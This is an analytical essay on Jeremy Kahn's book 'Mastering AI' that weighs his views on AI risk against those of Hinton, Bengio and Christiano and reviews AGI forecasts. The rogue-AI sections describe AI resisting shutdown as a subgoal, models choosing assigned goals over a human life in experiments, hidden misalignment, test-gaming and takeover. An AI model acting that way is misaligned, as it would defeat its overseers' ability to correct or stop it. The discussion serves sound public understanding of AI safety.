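# Jeremy Kahn on existential risk and AGI in "Mastering AI"

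## The book and its ranking of AI's dangers

Jeremy Kahn's *Mastering AI* surveys for general readers how artificial intelligence may affect people's minds, jobs, politics and wars, and finally the survival of the species. Simon & Schuster published it in July 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kahn's position on extinction is moderate. He thinks a superintelligent AI might one day threaten humanity, but that the chance is small. He supports putting some effort into removing that risk, but not at the expense of work on harms that AI already causes.

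Kahn has covered AI since 2016, first for Bloomberg and then for Fortune, which he rejoined in 2019 and where he is now AI editor, according to his Fortune profile, *Jeremy Kahn*. His interviewees for the book included Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *AI could deliver us a superpowered future* (Kahn, 2024), the newsletter essay that launched the book. At a launch event (Dailymotion, 2024), Fortune's editor-in-chief asked him whether he trusted the leaders of these companies. He answered, "No, and none of us should," explaining that companies' profit motives do not always match what society wants.

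### Kahn's terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as an engineered pandemic. Near-term harms are those Kahn thinks AI can already cause, including fraud, misinformation, inequality and weakened thinking skills.

At the launch event, Kahn described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system as smart as a human, though not necessarily as smart as all humans combined. Superintelligence, or ASI, would be smarter than all humans combined. AGI would supposedly lead to ASI through an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which an AI improves itself and each improvement speeds the next. The fear is that such a system would be a rogue AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend and which people cannot stop or correct.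 Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend.

Kahn's definition of AGI shifts a little from one interview to another. In *Debunking AI myths*, a Masters of Scale podcast from the same period, he defined it as having all the cognitive abilities of a human being. Speaking to the data company Alation that autumn, he added a requirement of learning efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to learn something new. A system could match people at most tasks and still fail this requirement. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.' But no one can agree* that the term has no universally accepted definition.

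### The order of the dangers

After an opening chapter on the history of AI, the book works outwards from the individual. Chapter 2 covers thinking and chapter 3 relationships. The following chapters cover jobs, companies, the economy, education, art, science and medicine, climate, democracy and war. Chapter 13, the last, covers extinction. Its title, "Lights Out for All of Us", comes from Altman's warning about what AI could mean if people were not careful.

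That chapter runs from page 230 to page 244, about 6% of the main text. Its length and position are weak evidence of how Kahn ranks the danger. The book moves from AI's effects on the individual mind to its effects on the whole species, so extinction would come last however likely it was. The chapter isn't unusually short either, since the average is eighteen pages and the chapters on relationships and climate have twelve each. Still, Kahn treats extinction as one subject among a dozen, while the people who fear it most would say that all the others depend on it.

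The introduction comes closer to a ranking. In one paragraph, Kahn lists the dangers that could follow if people make the wrong choices, in roughly rising order of severity. He begins with individual and collective enfeeblement. Social skills may atrophy, and workers may lose their power and motivation to machines. Unless governments act, inequality will grow and power will become more concentrated. Synthetic content may destroy trust and damage democracy, and AI's electricity use could set back the fight against climate change. Kahn then turns to mass death. AI might help someone engineer bioweapons, make wars deadlier for soldiers and civilians, or serve terrorists. Automating decisions about nuclear weapons could be "world-ending". He ends with a future superintelligence, which "could even pose a threat to our species".

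Kahn expresses less confidence as the dangers on his list become more severe. He says that wrong choices *will* enfeeble people, that AI *might* help with bioweapons, and that superintelligence *could even* threaten the species. He does not combine severity and likelihood, so the order of the list doesn't show which danger deserves the most money or attention. To decide that, a reader has to weigh a likely, moderate harm against an unlikely, total one.

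Kahn's confidence about the milder dangers rests partly on precedent. While researching the book, he noticed that people had once had many of the same fears about the printing press, television and the internet, and he thinks AI's effect on social isolation or distrust of the media differs from theirs only in degree. Precedent is less useful for judging the most serious dangers. Kahn writes that people had always known animals that were stronger and faster than they were, but nothing that could outthink them. If so, no earlier technology is comparable to a superintelligence.

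### Disasters that need no rogue AI

Of the lethal dangers on the list, only superintelligence requires a rogue AI. A bioweapon requires a person who wants to kill and a model that does what that person asks. An automated nuclear system could start a war over a false alarm without having any aims of its own. In a conventional war, software could speed up each side's decisions until nobody had time to halt an escalation. Someone who dismisses rogue AI as science fiction still has to deal with these other dangers. They also need different remedies, because perfect alignment would not stop a government from handing launch decisions to a computer.

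Kahn describes the nuclear case as "world-ending." That wording places it among the existential risks, so superintelligence accounts for only part of the existential danger in the book. Unease like his about such automation goes back decades. The first chapter describes Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built Eliza, the first chatbot, in the 1960s and then turned against his own field. Weizenbaum argued that software should never make decisions with irreversible consequences, even if it learned to do every human task as well as a person. Kahn thinks most of Weizenbaum's criticisms remain valid.

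### Autonomous weapons and total war

In his interviews, Kahn's longest arguments about catastrophe concern war. He told Alation that a total war involves a whole society, including the home front, and turns industry over to the war effort. The United States probably last fought one in the Second World War, and Ukraine is fighting one now, whereas Iraq and Afghanistan were limited conflicts for America.

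Kahn reasons that autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, push states towards total war. As these weapons take over the front line, there are fewer soldiers there to hit, and destroying machines puts little pressure on an enemy that can send more. An army facing remotely piloted drones can try to strike the centre where the pilots work, but autonomous drones have no pilots. To hurt the enemy enough to end the war, an attacker must therefore strike beyond the front line, at political leaders, weapons factories, chip production and the training of the enemy's next AI models.

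His interviewer, Satyen Sangani, asked whether Israel's attacks on Hezbollah's leaders were an example. Kahn thought they didn't quite fit, because Israel had set out to eliminate Hamas completely, and a war aim like that leads to attacks on political leaders whatever weapons are used. He argued that the war widens even if neither side began with such an aim, because there is nobody to fight at the front.

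Kahn predicts this from incentives and cites no war that has yet followed the pattern. The Second World War became total with millions of soldiers in the field, so a war can clearly become total without empty front lines. A state that runs short of expensive machines may also sue for peace as readily as one that runs short of men. The argument is most worrying when applied to nuclear powers, which Kahn did not do in the interview. A government that sees its command system under attack may launch first because it fears losing the ability to retaliate, and this would turn a catastrophic risk into an existential one without superintelligence.

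Kahn worries more about AI in warfare than about most of his other subjects. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he called its spread "truly terrifying" and asked governments to regulate lethal autonomous weapons. He said that, judging by the technology in use in Ukraine and Gaza, some of the doomsday scenarios human rights campaigners had feared for decades were very close.

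### The dangers Kahn thinks neglected

Kahn thinks that much less dramatic dangers get too little attention, chiefly the threat to "our minds and the way we think". In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Risks of Too Much AI*, he explains how this could happen. A search engine returns links, so users at least have to notice where information comes from, whereas a chatbot gives a fluent answer that is easy to accept without considering its source. Chatbots also encourage people to believe that writing and thinking are separate, so that they can supply some bullet points and leave the essay to the machine. Kahn holds that people discover the holes in an argument by writing it out, and he fears that those who give up writing will reason less well. He would instead have the person write the draft and the AI criticise it.

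One of the podcast's hosts, Shervin Khodabandeh of the consultancy BCG, cited an experiment in support. BCG, together with MIT, Harvard and Wharton, had about a thousand consultants work with ChatGPT. It helped them with creative tasks, but it was weaker on problems of business strategy, where the consultants relied on it too much and made mistakes. The result is good evidence of misplaced trust during a task, but Kahn's claim is about a lasting loss of skill. To test that, researchers would have to take the tool away afterwards and see how people managed.

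His other main worry of this kind is that AI will push empathy out of decisions about people. Kahn thinks empathy comes from lived experience, which software lacks, so a chatbot can only imitate it. This matters in practice wherever a decision can ruin a life. In the launch essay, Kahn lists law enforcement, military affairs, lending and social welfare, and the most important step he recommends is to keep human judgement and empathy central in such fields.

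Having a person present is not enough, however. Kahn spent time with NASA researchers who had found that people monitor automated systems badly. Their vigilance improved only when the researchers introduced faults at random intervals. This finding applies to weapons as much as to loans, and it connects the near-term harms to his fears about war. He told Masters of Scale that most of what could go wrong with existing AI comes from "taking the human out of the loop".

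Kahn ranks the popular fear of mass unemployment very low, and at the launch event he called it "a complete red herring". He opens his own summary of the book, in Kovnat's *Why We Need a Robot Tax* (2024), with the same point, but adds the caveat "at least not anytime soon". He argues there that AI cannot do all the tasks that make up most jobs, and that the demand for accountants, lawyers and doctors exceeds the supply.

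### A "remote" risk without a number

Kahn states the ranking most compactly in the launch essay of 9 July 2024. He lists lost cognitive and social skills, lower wages, concentrated corporate power, inequality, fraud, cybercrime, misinformation, damage to democracy, and tension between the United States and China, and says that existing technology already carries all of these risks. He calls the chance that superintelligence could pose an existential risk "remote—but not completely nonexistent", and says that work on it should not crowd out work on the other risks.

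The essay omits bioweapons and automated nuclear decisions, which the book places between these two groups. The choice therefore looks starker than it does in the book, because only everyday harms and a distant, advanced AI remain. The essay also leaves out the mass killing that people might do with much less advanced AI.

At the launch event Kahn said that he did not think the existential risk from AI was huge, but that it was "not nonexistent either". He gives no probability in the essay, the book's introduction or his interviews about the book, and none has surfaced elsewhere. Others have given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

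"Remote" doesn't give a number, so it is impossible to tell how far apart the two men are, and the size of the gap matters. The word could describe a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, which amounts to eight million expected deaths and would belong near the top of any list of dangers. It could also describe a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to eight thousand expected deaths. Several of the near-term harms could plausibly outweigh that, at least for someone who counts only people alive today.

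Kahn gave different answers when interviewers asked what worried him most. He told Masters of Scale that he worried about companies paying to shape a chatbot's answers, political disinformation, and the persuasive power of chatbots. He told Washington AI Network that war was one of his greatest concerns. He did not put superintelligence first in either interview, and at the launch event he discussed existential risk only when an audience member raised it at the end.

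### Reviews

Reviewers liked the book's balance. Publishers Weekly's *Mastering AI* (2024) praised Kahn as "levelheaded" and the book as "one of the more convincing assessments" of how AI will change society. That review discusses art, education, work and policing but never mentions extinction. Kirkus Reviews' *Mastering AI* called Kahn "a reliable guide" but found a key weakness in his remedies. He wants "Goldilocks" solutions but does not show how anyone would devise or implement them. The reviewer wrote that political institutions have dealt poorly with technology so far, and that the social consensus for limits on AI that Kahn hints at seemed "more hopeful than realistic".

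The complaint is fairer about politics than about policy design, because Kahn does have specific proposals. He wants a robot tax on companies that deploy AI and carry out mass layoffs while their profits grow. He also wants a federal law that sets general principles and leaves the details to an agency, which could revise them as the technology changes. But he told Alation that he did not know when Congress would act, and he said at the launch event that AI companies ask for regulation and then oppose each actual proposal. The difficulty is greatest with superintelligence, because he asks a great deal of governments to prevent a risk he calls remote. He said at the same event that nobody should build such a system before working out how to control it, and that the only way to prevent one is to inspect what companies are doing and limit what they may build.

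## Rogue AI: the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, and Kahn's answer

Researchers who fear rogue AI would mostly welcome Kahn's condition that nobody build a superintelligence before learning how to control it, but they would object to the word "remote". The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the technology they now warn about and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun.

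Kahn's first chapter presents Hinton as a pioneer of neural networks. It describes how Hinton, then a young postdoctoral researcher, worked with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in the 1980s on backpropagation, a way of training networks with many layers. Training adjusts the settings of each artificial neuron after a wrong answer, and backpropagation calculates how much each one contributed to the error. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Nobody can simply read those rules off its billions of settings either, and much of the case for extinction risk rests on not knowing them.

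### Intelligence without shared aims

Hinton restated his warning in Toronto in November 2026, at three public evenings that he hosted. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

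The main difficulty, in his view, is that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want". A system might understand human wishes perfectly and still pursue other aims. Hinton added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared humans supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", though the gap could be much wider.

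The comparison explains why supervision might fail but doesn't prove that it must. Unlike an AI's developers, the child did not design the adult and cannot test thousands of copies of him first. A baby also gets its way with far cleverer parents because they care about it. In *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview with Kantrowitz, Hinton discussed whether future AI systems could be designed to care about humans in a similar way.

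### Why a machine might resist being switched off

A machine could resist shutdown without fearing death. Whatever its aim, it will usually achieve less once someone turns it off, so a capable planner has a reason to stay on unless its makers have found a way to remove that reason. Staying on then becomes a subgoal, which the system pursues because it helps with another goal. Money and computing power also help with most aims, so the same reasoning applies to them.

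Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that building machines much smarter than people, with "preservation goals" of their own, was "like creating a competitor to humanity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Such a competitor could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking gave the example of an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill. The engineer has nothing against the ants, but they are in the way.

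Bengio also pointed to experiments in which a model had to choose between its assigned goals and a human life, and said that in some circumstances a model might choose the goals. That is evidence against the assumption that a model trained on human writing will always put human life first. But the experimenters had removed every other option, so the results don't show how often a model would face such a choice in ordinary use, or whether it could act on its decision if people tried to stop it.

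Another of Bengio's arguments does not depend on accidental subgoals. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023, he said that some people want to create machines that are smarter than humans, independent of them and built to preserve themselves. He thought working towards such a system should be a crime, as cloning humans is. He therefore divides the problem into a technical part and a social part. Researchers must find a safe method, and governments must make sure everyone uses it, even though an unsafe system may be faster and cheaper to build.

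### No known method of control

Bengio said in the same interview that he had once taken the technical part lightly. A few years earlier, he might have answered that people would simply build machines that did what they wanted. Then he read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and began to see that this was harder than it sounded. By 2023 he thought researchers did not have "the inkling of a way" to do it that was convincingly safe.

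One of the most important ways AI companies train models to behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano developed. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. At the Toronto lectures, Christiano and Hinton called it a temporary band-aid, Field reported. Hinton objected that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. A model that is honest and a model that has merely learnt what raters reward can give identical answers for as long as the raters can check them. Their answers diverge once the work becomes too difficult to check, as nearly all of a superintelligence's work would be.

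Bengio is looking for a technical solution. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build a "non-agentic" AI, one that does not pursue goals. Such an AI could help keep companies' AI systems safe.

### From losing control to extinction

Even if people lost control of a superintelligence, it would not necessarily kill them. Bengio told Obsolete that he did not know whether the outcome would be extinction, and that he preferred the term "loss of control". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano said in Toronto that an AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if they survived. Permanent loss of self-determination is also an existential risk, so the case does not depend on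 explaining how AI would kill everyone.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Obsolete reported that the median respondent in a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Bengio admits that he cannot calculate the risk, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no statistics to consult. He regards regulation as insurance against something people do not understand well enough.

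In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) set out how an optimist can reply. He was reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are far surer of doom than Bengio, but his doubts also apply to the milder argument. Engineers can stop training, test a model and change it, whereas nobody supervised human evolution. Researchers could use today's AI systems to help align the next ones. A superintelligence would also need laboratories, weapons or accomplices, and cheaper AI models could monitor its messages for signs of plotting. Visible accidents might also frighten governments into acting.

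How reassuring these replies are depends largely on whether AI improves gradually. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one have a fair chance of working on the next. A sudden jump could produce a system able to defeat safeguards that nobody had tested against anything like it. Kahn thinks such a jump is far from certain, but he also writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

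### What Kahn accepts and what he doubts

The publisher's free sample of *Mastering AI* ends long before chapter 13, where Kahn makes his full argument about extinction. Outside the book, he addressed the risk most directly at the July 2024 launch event, when an audience member asked how people could prevent machines from becoming smarter than humans.

Kahn accepts much of the case. In the introduction, he writes that humans might not be "the preeminent intelligence on the planet" for much longer, which is where Hinton's worry starts. At the launch event, he said that people understand very little about how large language models work, and that the concepts inside them do not exactly match human ones. He also largely shares the criticisms of Weizenbaum, the inventor of Eliza, who warned in 1976 that many AI systems were too complex for even their creators to understand and therefore hard to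 control.

Kahn is more hopeful about what people can do. He said that AGI might be closer than superintelligence and that he was optimistic about finding ways to control "some of these systems". He did not extend that optimism to superintelligence. He said that controlling one was hard even to think about and still needed a lot of research. That was the reason for his condition, and in the meantime he wanted money, time and clever people devoted to the problem.

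Kahn and Bengio disagree less about policy than their language suggests, since both want outside inspection and legal limits on what companies may build. But Bengio considers the danger urgent, while Kahn expects to have time for the research. Kahn's position therefore depends heavily on his forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

### Can a risk that is "not huge" support a ban?

Kahn's ban on building superintelligence before the control problem is solved can be reasonable even though he considers the overall risk small. The overall risk is the chance that somebody builds such a system too early, multiplied by the chance that it then destroys humanity. If each chance is one in ten, the overall risk is one in a hundred, which Kahn could fairly call "not huge". But the ban applies to a company about to switch on an uncontrolled superintelligence, and that company would be taking a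 one-in-ten risk of destroying humanity.

Waiting also delays benefits. Kahn expects AI to help find new medicines, and a superintelligence might find many more. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so waiting up to thirteen years to remove that chance would still save lives on balance. At one in a hundred, the break-even wait falls to sixteen months, and at one in a thousand, to about seven weeks.

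These sums count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who gives weight to those lives should accept a much longer wait. More modest assumptions about the benefits also favor a longer wait, as does the fact that extinction, unlike a government ban, is irreversible. Bengio doesn't do this sort of calculation, and told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of such a catastrophe would be unacceptable, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Kahn's condition can be defended without taking such an absolute position, but without a probability he cannot say how many years of delay it would justify.

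### Regulation and SB 1047

Kahn does not expect companies to impose such a condition on themselves. In his launch essay, he wrote that the lack of regulation "should scare us". He told Alation that he did not think AI leaders were simply being hypocritical when they asked for rules while their companies lobbied against them. He thought many of them personally wanted a government to restrain the race but felt obliged as executives to keep going. They were almost "begging the regulators to stop them". He had the impression that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei felt much the same pressure as Sam Altman. If he is right, a company's good intentions offer little protection, because it will fear losing to a competitor that doesn't share them.

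SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, came closest to testing Kahn's views. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Kahn told Alation that it was "not a bad piece of legislation" and a step in the right direction. He liked its focus on disasters causing more than $500 million in damage and its exemption for smaller models. He had some sympathy with critics who feared that a business that fine-tuned a model, or trained it a little further for its own use, could become liable for faults in its original training. The only thing he found really unreasonable was that California was acting alone, because he wants one federal law instead of fifty state ones.

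Liability is a weak deterrent against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, so a law against rogue AI has to work mainly by requiring precautions before a disaster, such as assessing and reducing a model's risks. Kahn also praised the European Union's AI Act for concentrating on how businesses use AI and on the risk of each use. That approach suits lending or medicine, but a rogue AI could cause harm inside the company that made it, before any customer used it. Kahn partly allowed for this when he said some models are so general that the law must deal with the model itself.

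His condition is also in tension with his wish to protect innovation. The summary of his interview in The MAD Podcast's *An inside look at "Mastering AI"* (2024) mentions regulation that reduces risks "without stifling innovation", but a ban on superintelligence would stifle what several of the largest AI companies are trying to build.

### Written constitutions

Kahn saw promise in one technical safeguard, Anthropic's method of training its model, Claude, to check its own answers against a written constitution of principles. He told Alation that the method worked relatively well and made Claude harder to misuse than some rival systems, though not impossible. He thought it would matter more for AI agents, which act in the world as well as answer questions, because a constitution could forbid certain actions outright.

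He worried about who should write the constitution. He said that when Anthropic polled Americans, about two-thirds agreed on a set of general principles, while the other third strongly disagreed and wanted more weight on individual freedom. A constitution for a very powerful AI would have to settle such disputes for everyone who used it.

Hinton's objection to human feedback applies here too. Training can reward a model for answers that comply with a constitution without instilling the principles. The model also does some of the judging, and a model with hidden aims would be a poor judge of its own conduct. Constitutions are useful against ordinary misuse, where the model is broadly aligned with the user and needs to know the limits, but they are much weaker protection against the rogue AI that Hinton and Bengio fear.

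### What the evidence from Anthropic suggests

By 2026 there was better evidence about control than Kahn had when he wrote the book. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims, and judged the risk low. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, and that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely. It thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It also acknowledged that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grew, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

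METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

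This is a problem for Kahn's optimism about control. If today's models are safe mainly because they cannot do enough damage, their good record is weak evidence that people could control much stronger ones. The same point supports his condition, which would prevent anyone from using that record to justify building a superintelligence. Anthropic's assessment has also become slightly less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk from its models "very low, but not fully negligible".

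In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much wider access to company data. This review covered the risk from AI that automates AI research, and METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. An intelligence explosion would supposedly begin with automated research, so a regulator enforcing Kahn's condition would need to watch such research closely.

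Such a regulator would also have to decide when somebody had solved the control problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is too immature for that. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to seize control, and a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learnt to pass it. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents involving misbehaving AI. She supports outside checks on such commitments, but thinks companies must first make safety claims that an outsider could show to be false.

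## How soon AGI might come: Kahn's forecast and the record since

The time researchers and governments have to settle such questions depends on when AGI arrives and how quickly superintelligence would follow. In 2024, Kahn expected AGI to take more than five years and superintelligence to take longer. Five years after the book's publication will be July 2029, so it is too early to know whether he was right. His reasons can already be tested, and some have held up better than others.

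### What Kahn predicted

In chapter 1, Kahn writes that competition between technology companies is pushing the world towards a single AI system that could match or exceed people at almost any cognitive task. He adds that many people doubt this moment is near, but that "it is closer than ever". This commits him to very little, because any future event gets closer with time.

He was more specific at Fortune's launch event in July 2024, where he said that AGI would "perhaps" come in the next decade and that superintelligence was "a ways off". He thought AGI was probably possible, but that autumn he told Alation that he did not expect it in the next five years, roughly the period he had in mind for the book.

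These statements are consistent with one another, and together they rule out AGI before about 2029 but allow for it by 2034. They are harder to reconcile with a passage in the introduction, where Kahn writes that AI is excellent at imitating understanding, thought and creativity but in most cases incapable of the real thing, "and probably always will be". The two views are compatible only if a system could match human performance without thinking as people do.

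Kahn returned to the forecast in April 2025 in *AI industry 'timelines' to human-like AGI are getting shorter* (Kahn, 2025). He explained that his prediction about jobs had assumed no AGI in the next five years. If it came sooner, many organisations would be tempted to automate, and two years would not be long enough for people to move into new work. His dismissal of mass unemployment as a red herring therefore depends on his AGI forecast. He ended the column by hoping that the AI companies' timelines were wrong.

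### Shorter forecasts from the laboratories

Kahn acknowledged to Alation that people at the leading laboratories disagreed with him. Some were convinced that AGI would come within five years, and some thought two or three years quite possible. In the April 2025 column, he listed several similar public forecasts. Dario Amodei expected AGI by 2027, as did a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Researchers at Google DeepMind called 2030 plausible.

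The laboratories did not all agree. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Demis Hassabis thought existing systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun said that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they could not predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

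People inside the laboratories see models before the public does, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously. Their companies also gain when investors believe that AGI is near. But LeCun has an interest too, since he has founded a company to pursue a rival approach, and Hassabis is more cautious than Amodei although he runs a competing laboratory. Expert opinion is also weak evidence about 2029 because it has changed so much within a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, scepticism about short timelines spread in 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion.

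### What would count as AGI

Some of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means. Kahn told Alation that AGI was a moving target because nobody had defined it well. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (March 2026), he showed how widely the definitions differed. Huang was answering a podcaster who had asked when an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits.

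Researchers have proposed stricter tests. A Google DeepMind team identified ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and suggested that an AGI must at least match the median adult in all of them. A model that surpassed every human at mathematics would still fail if its memory were worse than the median adult's. Another team, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and including Yoshua Bengio, also used ten areas and gave models an overall score. The best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 57%.

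Kahn has changed his definition of AGI, which could affect whether his forecast is judged correct. In the April 2025 column, he described AGI as a model that performs at least as well as people at most tasks, and left out the learning efficiency he had required a few months earlier. A system that met only this looser definition by 2029 would already threaten many jobs.

### Learning from few examples

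Inefficient learning was one of Kahn's two main reasons for thinking AGI was not close. He told Alation that a trained model can often handle a request without being shown an example, but that training it takes many more examples than a person needs to learn a subject. He did not expect a solution soon. According to the book, OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT, on text that included more than 2.5 billion web pages. A person who read one page a minute without sleeping would need about 4,750 years to finish them.

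The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests one side of this problem. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that existing knowledge is a poor measure of it. In earlier versions, the test-taker saw a few examples of a pattern in a coloured grid and had to apply the hidden rule to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, is interactive. An AI agent must explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and keep learning over many steps.

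When the third version came out, Kahn wrote that these abilities came naturally to people but were still at the frontier of AI research.

The benchmark measures how quickly a trained model picks up a new task, not how much data its training required. A model could score 100% and still have needed thousands of years' worth of reading, so that score would not answer Kahn's literal complaint about training.

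The need for so much data is a weaker objection to AGI than he suggests, though, because a company can train a model once and then run many copies, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. It should hold AI back most where data is scarce, as in crafts that people teach by demonstration. The lack of lasting memory may be more serious. A person who learns a game this week will probably remember it next month, but a model can learn during a session without changing permanently. At Davos, Hassabis listed continuous learning and long-term memory as gaps separate from learning from a few examples.

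### The self-driving comparison

Kahn's other main reason was AI's unreliability. Alation's interviewer asked whether AGI was about three years away or more like self-driving cars, which always seem to be ten years away. Kahn said it was more like the cars, but he did not mean that AGI would never come. Driverless cars already operated in a few places, and other cars were gaining driver-assistance features. He imagined a car that could drive itself in good weather but still needed a person when it rained. He expected AI to take over work just as gradually, with hallucinations, or invented facts, keeping it from replacing people completely.

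Even small error rates matter, because errors accumulate over a long task. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, described a study that chained three medical tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97%. The combined system scored 74%, the product of the three figures. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. It can succeed more often only if it notices and corrects its mistakes.

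In the same column, Kahn reported on a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and four other computer scientists. They tested models released in the 18 months up to late November 2025 and found that reliability had improved with each release, but half as fast as average accuracy on a general test of AI agents and one-seventh as fast on simulated customer service. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 73%.

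Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains part of the gap by comparing two ways of measuring success. One counts the tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts, and the other counts only those it solves every time. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will almost certainly solve a task at least once in five tries, but has only a 59% chance of solving it all five times. The first measure suits a researcher looking for a single good answer, while a bank that lets an agent make payments needs the second.

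The bank would also want an agent that can identify when it is likely to be wrong and that avoids disastrous mistakes. In the tests by Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues that Kahn described, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall reliability, at 85% each. But Gemini 3 Pro scored only 52% for identifying when its answers were likely to be accurate and 25% for avoiding potentially catastrophic mistakes, so a high overall score can hide the weakness that matters most for a particular job.

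These results support Kahn's view that a capable model can still make mistakes that mean people must supervise it. They cover no model released after November 2025, so they are weaker evidence about later ones. Human workers also make mistakes, so an employer deciding whether to replace them would compare how often workers and models make mistakes and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Unreliability also matters less when results are easy to check. A programmer can have an agent write five versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests, while a car gets only one attempt at a junction. Full automation may therefore come early in work that software can check. It may come late in work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, and Kahn's comparison fits that kind of work much better.

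He has sometimes expected too much of AI as well. He told Alation he was "pretty sure" that within two years he would be able to ask an assistant to research and book a holiday in Rome. About eighteen months later, he asked Perplexity's Computer, an AI agent, to look into flights for a business trip. It worked for 45 minutes and failed, although it had booked him a slot at his local recycling centre. One attempt is weak evidence, but this is the sort of uneven performance one would expect from the self-driving comparison.

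### The doubt about an intelligence explosion

Kahn told Alation that he did not expect an intelligence explosion any time soon, and that he thought progress would be gradual here too. His doubt follows partly from his AGI forecast, because an explosion that begins with AGI cannot come before it. But an AI does not have to match people at everything to speed up AI research. Writing code and running experiments well may be enough, even if the AI misreads pictures or forgets last week's work.

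By June 2025 Kahn was less doubtful. Sam Altman had written that the "takeoff" had started, meaning that AI was helping researchers build better AI, though not yet rewriting itself without them. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) concluded that Altman "may indeed be right". He relied on the Darwin Goedel Machine, an experiment by Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and researchers at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo.

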